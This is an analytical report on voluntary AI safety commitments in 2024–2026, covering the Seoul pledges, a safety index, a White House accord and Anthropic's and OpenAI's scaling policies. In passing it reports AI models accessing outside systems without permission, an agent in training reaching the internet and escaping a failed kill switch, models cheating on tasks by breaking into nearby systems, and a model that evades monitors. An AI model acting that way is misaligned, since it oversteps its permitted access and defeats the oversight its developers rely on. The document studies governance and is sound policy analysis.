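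This is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated step if a stated threshold is reached. Here, the company promises to pause until it has adequate safeguards. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, stressing that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had accepted this too. For the first time, rivals in several countries had publicly made the same promise.

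But each company chose its own thresholds, and so decided how deep its promise was, in Downs and colleagues' sense. A company that set its thresholds very high would have promised almost nothing. The companies also agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except for sensitive commercial information, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks. No one was responsible for ruling on whether a company had crossed its own threshold.

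Publishing a framework was the one part with a date, and most of the original 16 signatories met it.

| Signatories | Safety framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Published before they signed |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Published between the signing and the deadline |
| xAI | Draft by the deadline; finished version in August 2025 |
| Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai | None by June 2026 |
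| Mistral | No full framework by June 2026 |
| IBM, Inflection, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute | Outside the 2026 index discussed below |

Nine companies had published their frameworks on time. xAI's draft applied only to future models, and the company missed its own May 2025 deadline for replacing it. The entries for Z.ai and Mistral come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which lists Z.ai as having no published framework and urges Mistral to publish a full one.

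The deadline probably did have an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. A general interest in safety might explain why they wrote frameworks at some point, but not why all three published them then. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had frameworks, so they aren't evidence either way. The first of the six predictions is that companies will keep promises like this one, which are easy to fulfill and check.

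### How good the frameworks are

Publishing a framework is no evidence that it would stop a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that even the fuller frameworks of 2026 sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides. It could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. It also asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisers.

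xAI's framework shows most plainly how a company can publish a document on thresholds without making an if-then commitment. According to the institute, no procedure connects a breach of xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model. The framework has the "if" but not the "then".

Companies published more detailed frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. This timing fits the prediction that the threat of regulation raises compliance, but it also makes later improvements harder to attribute to the Seoul commitments.

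The institute's Summer 2026 index covers much more than frameworks, rating nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Wang and colleagues relied only on what companies say about themselves, but the institute also used safety benchmarks, incident records and its own survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

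| Company | Overall grade and score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Signed at Seoul | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes | No |
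| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes | No |

Signing at Seoul did not guarantee a good framework, or any framework. Among the signatories, Z.ai got the same grade as Alibaba and Mistral did no better than DeepSeek, though neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had signed. The reviewers attributed Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than the company's own initiative. The five best frameworks all belong to signatories, but three of those companies had frameworks before Seoul.

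No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival.

### The weakened promises to pause

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do, which lets a company lower its safeguards if its rivals do not match them. The reviewers described the changes as moving the goalposts and thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

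The argument for a competitor clause is serious. A company that pauses alone gives up revenue and influence, and if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the public may be no safer. But every company can use this argument, and if they all do, no company pauses. The fisheries commissions had the same problem.

By mid-2026 the companies were asking for a joint pause instead. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All these proposals would require companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and they left open what would trigger the pause, what would end it, and who would decide.

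The pattern so far fits the first prediction well. Most companies published their frameworks, which required little sacrifice, while the four best-placed companies weakened the part that could have prevented a release. The second prediction is that companies revise a burdensome promise as it comes close to constraining them. Testing this requires comparing the date of each change with what the company knew about its models at the time, and a scorecard published twice a year is too coarse for that.

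### Criticism of the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that its panel includes several prominent researchers who share that concern, including Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Reviewers who believe a disaster may be close will probably grade harshly. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether one or two severe reviewers pulled the averages down. Small differences in scores also matter near the grade boundaries, since Anthropic was 0.04 points short of a B- and xAI was 0.05 short of a pass.

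This is a good reason not to read much into the difference between a B and a C. It is a weaker objection to the finding about pause pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's policy, though people may still disagree about whether a particular change was a sensible correction.

Mistral objected that the index penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights for anyone to download. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on that power.

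The grades are consistent with Mistral's complaint, since four of the five lowest-ranked companies (Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral) are known for open-weight models. Some of the indicators, such as monitoring a company's own use of its models, suit closed developers better. But Mistral did not explain in its reply why a company that signed at Seoul need not publish a full framework. Assessment before release arguably matters more for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Customers can remove safety controls as well as add them.

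The survey may also have distorted the ranking. The five companies that answered it had the five highest scores. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence, and taking part is one of the 37 indicators. Some of the gap in scores may therefore reflect cooperation with the institute.

### Scorecards as a substitute for inspectors

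An outside scorecard cannot create a sanction (S in the inequality C < p × S + R), but it can increase the loss of reputation (R) by making a broken pledge easier to notice. The safety index should do this better than the annual assessment of the forest declarations because it names each company and ranks it against its rivals.

Companies do seem to notice the index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and so has an obvious reason to think this, told Axios that the survey was influencing internal discussions, and that more than half the companies had taken part after showing little interest at first. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two latest editions, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Whatever pressure the index exerted, it did not stop four companies from weakening their pause pledges, the most demanding of their promises, while the institute was grading them.

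The main limitation is that neither Wang and colleagues nor the institute could enter a company, examine an unreleased model or test how well a company guards its model weights. Their scores mostly depend on what each company chooses to publish or to disclose in a survey.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration returned to voluntary commitments after several incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. In August the government and the companies agreed on a voluntary framework for official reviews of frontier models, but the government kept the rules private, according to *Washington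 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

On 29 September President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier sets of pledges, did not sign the accord.

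webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text. Each company must have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
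- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The controls must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is plainly a response to the recent incidents. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

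This pledge is stronger than the 2023 one because it requires an outside auditor, and the 2023 pledge had no equivalent requirement. But none of its four requirements sets a threshold or specifies when to hold back a model. Several of the companies' leaders had been calling for slower development that same month, but the text they signed does not provide for it.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
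|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Eight general commitments on testing, security and openness | Publish a framework; do not develop or deploy above its thresholds | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Complaints | No formal channel | No formal channel | No formal channel |
| Measurement | None planned; later outside studies | Companies' own tests; outside scorecards | Auditors that the companies hire |
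| Decisions | Each company | Each company | Each company, overseen by its board committee |
| Cost | Mostly staff time and security | Potentially an unreleased model | Fees, staff and some loss of secrecy |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Result | 53 percent average for disclosure by the end of 2024 | Most frameworks published; four leading pause pledges weakened | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

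Trump called the accord "morally binding". The government announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Trump continued to oppose federal legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it more as a finished job and said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

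Outside reactions to the Joint Commitment ranged from cautious approval to rejection. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions open. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies can reduce the risks.

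Wheeler's objection is a serious problem for the audits. As under Gujarat's old system, each company hires its own auditor, with no central pool of money, random assignment or back-checks. There is also no agreed standard for passing an AI audit, so a friendly auditor could help a company pass by asking easier questions, without falsifying anything.

The accord originally had no dates either. On 3 December 2026, officials met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and agreed on the first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five steps. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

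The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the committee's task is to review the company's compliance with the accord, but the published commitments do not require the company to release the result.

These deadlines test the first prediction more fairly than the Seoul frameworks do, because nobody yet knows how the companies will perform. If the prediction is right, most or all of them will have hired an auditor by the end of December, since doing so costs little for companies of their size and is easy to confirm. A harder test will come if an auditor finds that the controls on a profitable new model do not work, and the company has to choose between fixing them and releasing the model on time.

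## Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its promise to pause before the other three companies that weakened theirs. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework of this kind. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, Centre for the Governance of AI). Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026. It had never led to a pause.

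### The original promise and its exceptions

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. The policy matched levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model reached a dangerous level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would stop training or hold the model back until they were. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

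The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy firmly committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

The promise always had an exception, which Anthropic later broadened. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that this would add little to the danger. Anthropic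 would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to regulate.

Holden Karnofsky helped the research group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite at Anthropic. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he lists the goals as pushing companies to build safeguards quickly, testing practices that governments might later require, and building agreement about the risks.

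### What the policy achieved

The best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's conduct is that the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little biological risk. Under ASL-3, separate AI systems called classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block help with chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 also tightens security for model weights, for example by limiting how fast data can leave the company's network.

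Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this hard to misuse without something like the policy. The classifiers affected many teams, from the engineers who had to keep the product fast to the staff who dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked. A public goal with a named official behind it made these teams cooperate. This is an insider's account, as Karnofsky worked on the policy, but he also criticizes it. He doubts whether the result was worth all the effort and thinks the focus on model weights may have drawn attention from more ordinary security work.

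OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's policy within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea.

Anthropic has loosened some of the requirements. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and ran others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one had led to rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees capable of theft. That may be right, but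 the requirement still became easier to meet just as it took effect, as the second of the six predictions would suggest.

### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It drops the general promise to pause and the detailed requirements for future safety levels.

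Anthropic still commits unilaterally to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The old policy implied that its more capable models would need security good enough to resist theft by foreign states, but Anthropic now only recommends this to the industry. It also recommends that any developer whose AI could automate top-level research make a "strong argument" that even users backed by a powerful state could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and report on the results.

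The policy still contains two promises to delay, and both depend on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can show that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if there is strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until it is at least as careful as they are. It will also try to match any better safeguard that a rival adopts at a similar cost, but not necessarily by delaying a model.

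This reverses the competitor clause. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could lower them if a rival was reckless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which Anthropic expects to happen often. In that situation, the old policy kept the duty to pause, but the new one lets the company continue.

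In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding safety goals on which the company grades itself. Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewer may publish criticism but cannot stop a release.

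| | Before February 2026 | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Pause if safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Keep ASL-3 protections, publish reports and goals, delay in two narrow cases |
| Complaints | Staff, through internal channels; public criticism | The same, with more internal channels |
| Measurement | Mostly the company's own tests | The same, with outside review in limited cases |
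| Decisions | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Cost | Potentially years of delay | Mostly staff time and the running cost of safeguards |
| Penalty | Loss of reputation | Loss of reputation |
| Result | ASL-3 built; promise to pause withdrawn | Reports published; general release of new advanced models paused in November 2026 |

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one pauses while the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

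The argument can be put as an inequality. Let A be the risk a company removes by holding back its own model, f the chance that its pause leads other companies or governments to act, B the risk removed if they do, and L the extra risk from leaving the lead to less careful rivals. A lone pause makes the world safer if

A + f × B > L.

Karnofsky thinks f is low in the current political climate. He expects that a company pausing on ambiguous evidence would look alarmist, and that rivals not far behind would treat the pause as an opportunity. Williams and Freund give f more weight, because a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious. Nobody has measured f. L is also hard to judge, because it depends on how much more careful Anthropic is than its rivals, and Anthropic has a financial reason to think the difference is large.

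Even if the argument is correct, Anthropic could have kept the promise, because the competitor clause of 2024 already let it continue once a less careful rival had caught up. Karnofsky considered this but feared that using the clause would cause no alarm and would teach other companies to scrap a commitment whenever it became inconvenient. He also thought that staff could not work towards two incompatible sets of goals. Williams and Freund add that the clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

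The company's other argument is that the old policy discouraged honesty about what its models could do. Declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced a long pause. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed hackers by then without slowing down drastically. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable judgments.

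The auditors in Gujarat were under similar pressure, but the remedy there kept the legal limit and changed who chose and paid the auditors. Anthropic could likewise have let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold.

Such a body would have a harder job than measuring smoke. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the biological risk was either low or high. An outsider would have faced the same uncertainty, but would not have lost money by deciding that the threshold had been reached. Karnofsky points out that few organisations have the expertise and no ties to the company.

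### How close the threshold was

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

Meeting that threshold would have been a small burden for Anthropic, though the timing looks suspicious. The threshold required a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of its models pursuing the wrong goals, and Anthropic had just published a report on sabotage by the new model. The more burdensome requirements were further off. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction to one model. Still, he says these approaching requirements were distorting the company's work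 and were a reason for the change. Anthropic therefore revised a burdensome promise as it came closer to binding, though perhaps a year or two ahead. It kept the more manageable ASL-3 protections, so the case also fits the first prediction, but the two matches count as only one success.

### Was it a broken commitment?

Every version of the policy allowed amendments, and Anthropic changed the text openly. But many people had understood the promise as binding, partly because Anthropic employees told them it was. Zvi Mowshowitz collects examples in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger quoted the pause sentence and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound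 the company.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke its promises but was right to admit in advance that it would not keep them. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable but says people should still hold the company to account for adopting it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the stronger impression helped Anthropic dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and promote voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to regulation.

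Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that the company and many of its staff, himself included, presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, and calls this poor judgement. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for that impression. Thomas thinks the policy helped somewhat with recruitment but doubts that it made regulation less likely. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that the change was a U-turn.

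Anthropic's right to amend its promise to pause did not make the promise durable. The company apparently never released a model in violation of the pause rule, but it weakened the promise before keeping it required the sacrifice people had relied on the company to make.

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively but became more positive. They think it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it will not keep, and they value the Risk Reports. The loss of the pause promise troubled them less than it did others because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They worry, though, that rivals will weaken their own policies without publishing similar reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest commitments it could easily have made alone, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals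 or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of ability.

### The 2024 prediction

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this outcome in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (July 2024). They argued that companies would easily discard such policies once the policies became inconvenient. Frontier models need enormous investment, and they reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not fund models a company might refuse to release. Even a company founded to promote safety would therefore have to behave like any other profit-seeking business.

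The forecast came about 19 months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so it carries more weight than an explanation written afterwards. It was right about the promise to pause. But Anthropic did not discard the whole policy. It kept the ASL-3 protections despite their cost and its customers' complaints, and added new reporting requirements.

The outcome does not confirm their explanation either. A company that cared only about profit would have dropped the promise, but so might one that sincerely believed pausing alone would be dangerous. Gallagher combines the two views in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She finds evidence in Karnofsky's own account of the pressure that Hermle and Leicht described, and concludes that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

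### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in cases the policy did not cover. It also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, makes only a very weak commitment, to "strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

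The threshold for automated research has proved the hardest to define. A model now reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' normal progress. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of AI grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

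The July version added that even a dramatic contribution from AI does not count as doubling if other factors slow progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But this is also the less demanding reading of an unclear rule, as the third prediction would suggest, and it could postpone the duty to seek outside review. The same version lets the company show the fully unredacted Risk Report to as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. This protects secrets, but fewer people can notice and report a misleading public version.

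### Reports, goals and the August decision

Anthropic has kept to its publishing schedule so far, releasing a Risk Report with version 3.0 in February and another in August, close to the six-month limit. It has also met several Roadmap goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, compared the system with the outside researchers it pays to find them, and completed the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. This was a real research problem that Anthropic had been only moderately confident of solving, but the company also judged the result itself.

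Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues harmful goals across many situations, is very unlikely. If a model did have such goals, the company considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case for continuing therefore depends heavily on the judgement that the models do not have them. The report includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude, but this does not replace an independent review.

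That month Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI paused some of its own work days later. Anthropic's models had recently gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, because the company had accidentally given them internet access. The new policy worked as intended by making Anthropic explain its decision to continue, but nobody outside the company could overrule that decision.

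### Amodei's calls for a slower pace

If no company can safely pause alone, Anthropic should want a law that binds them all. Williams and Freund made this point in their assessment and thought the company's lobbying fell short of what its own argument implied. In the autumn of 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case more strongly. His first essay proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and seeking safety agreements with China while keeping export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals, and has begun working with the evaluators.

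*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever more capable AI with little human involvement), and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he sets no threshold for that belief.

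Anthropic's roadmap has a nearer deadline. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by that date. This is another promise to produce a document, so the first prediction is that Anthropic will keep it.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported in November, citing the Financial Times, that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

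In the same essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that the company would never accept a costly delay without a binding promise. But pausing general release does not by itself stop training or internal use. The pause also followed months of incidents and public criticism, when the sixth prediction would also lead us to expect more caution.

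In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. It is too early to know whether this pause will meet either condition.

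## OpenAI's Critical threshold, reached in 2026

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any model had triggered it. OpenAI still had a similar rule in August 2026, when tests suggested that its new model, Astra, might have reached the level at which the rule applied. In the four weeks between then and Astra's release, OpenAI stopped some of its training but let other work continue. Whether it kept its promise to halt depends on what it meant by that word.

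### What the framework requires

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

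The framework sets two capability thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent", so OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model, even if it never plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

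Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. That standard did not exist in April 2025. The framework lists detailed security practices for High models but none for Critical ones, and OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical.

OpenAI runs most of the tests itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leadership for one-year terms, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can report suspected violations, but outsiders have no formal way to complain.

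The 2025 version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but still allows it to lower its standards almost to the level of a reckless rival.

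Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it. Whenever the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger other companies' models already pose.

### Four weeks from warning to release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Several outside experts thought this showed that the models had reached the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). One of them was Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had complained in February about OpenAI's safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Johnson said a plain reading of the framework supported this view, but conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room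 for dispute.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It later called Astra, which was not involved in the break-in, its first Critical model, so it evidently never gave that rating to the models that were involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It tightened its security requirements and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

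OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown on 18 August. For two weeks the company had stopped training its latest models intended for release with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity. Smaller-scale training and testing continued.

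The company had also expanded its monitoring, so that automated systems now checked the reasoning and actions of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff were expected to stop the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, that would reduce the monitored work by about 17 percent (1 − 1/1.2).

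OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was indeed Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model went on sale as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards worked. In tests where attackers tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. In other tests, the models were given very hard tasks and could cheat by breaking into nearby systems. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first.

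But OpenAI admitted in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. That weakened the case for release, because monitoring was one of the main safeguards the company had just added. On 9 September OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, to caution that finding no failures in some tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

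### The September pause

On 20 September an AI agent in training reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep it offline. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. If August's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed. Staff may have tried to follow the rule and failed, since TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch did not work.

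OpenAI first stopped only the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its "safety case" had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Once this assumption proved false, OpenAI could no longer rely on the argument.

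The pause ended on 1 October, after OpenAI blocked the gap at two independent layers. ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services kept running throughout, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI decided never to resume the affected run and to start a new one with more training against such behaviour.

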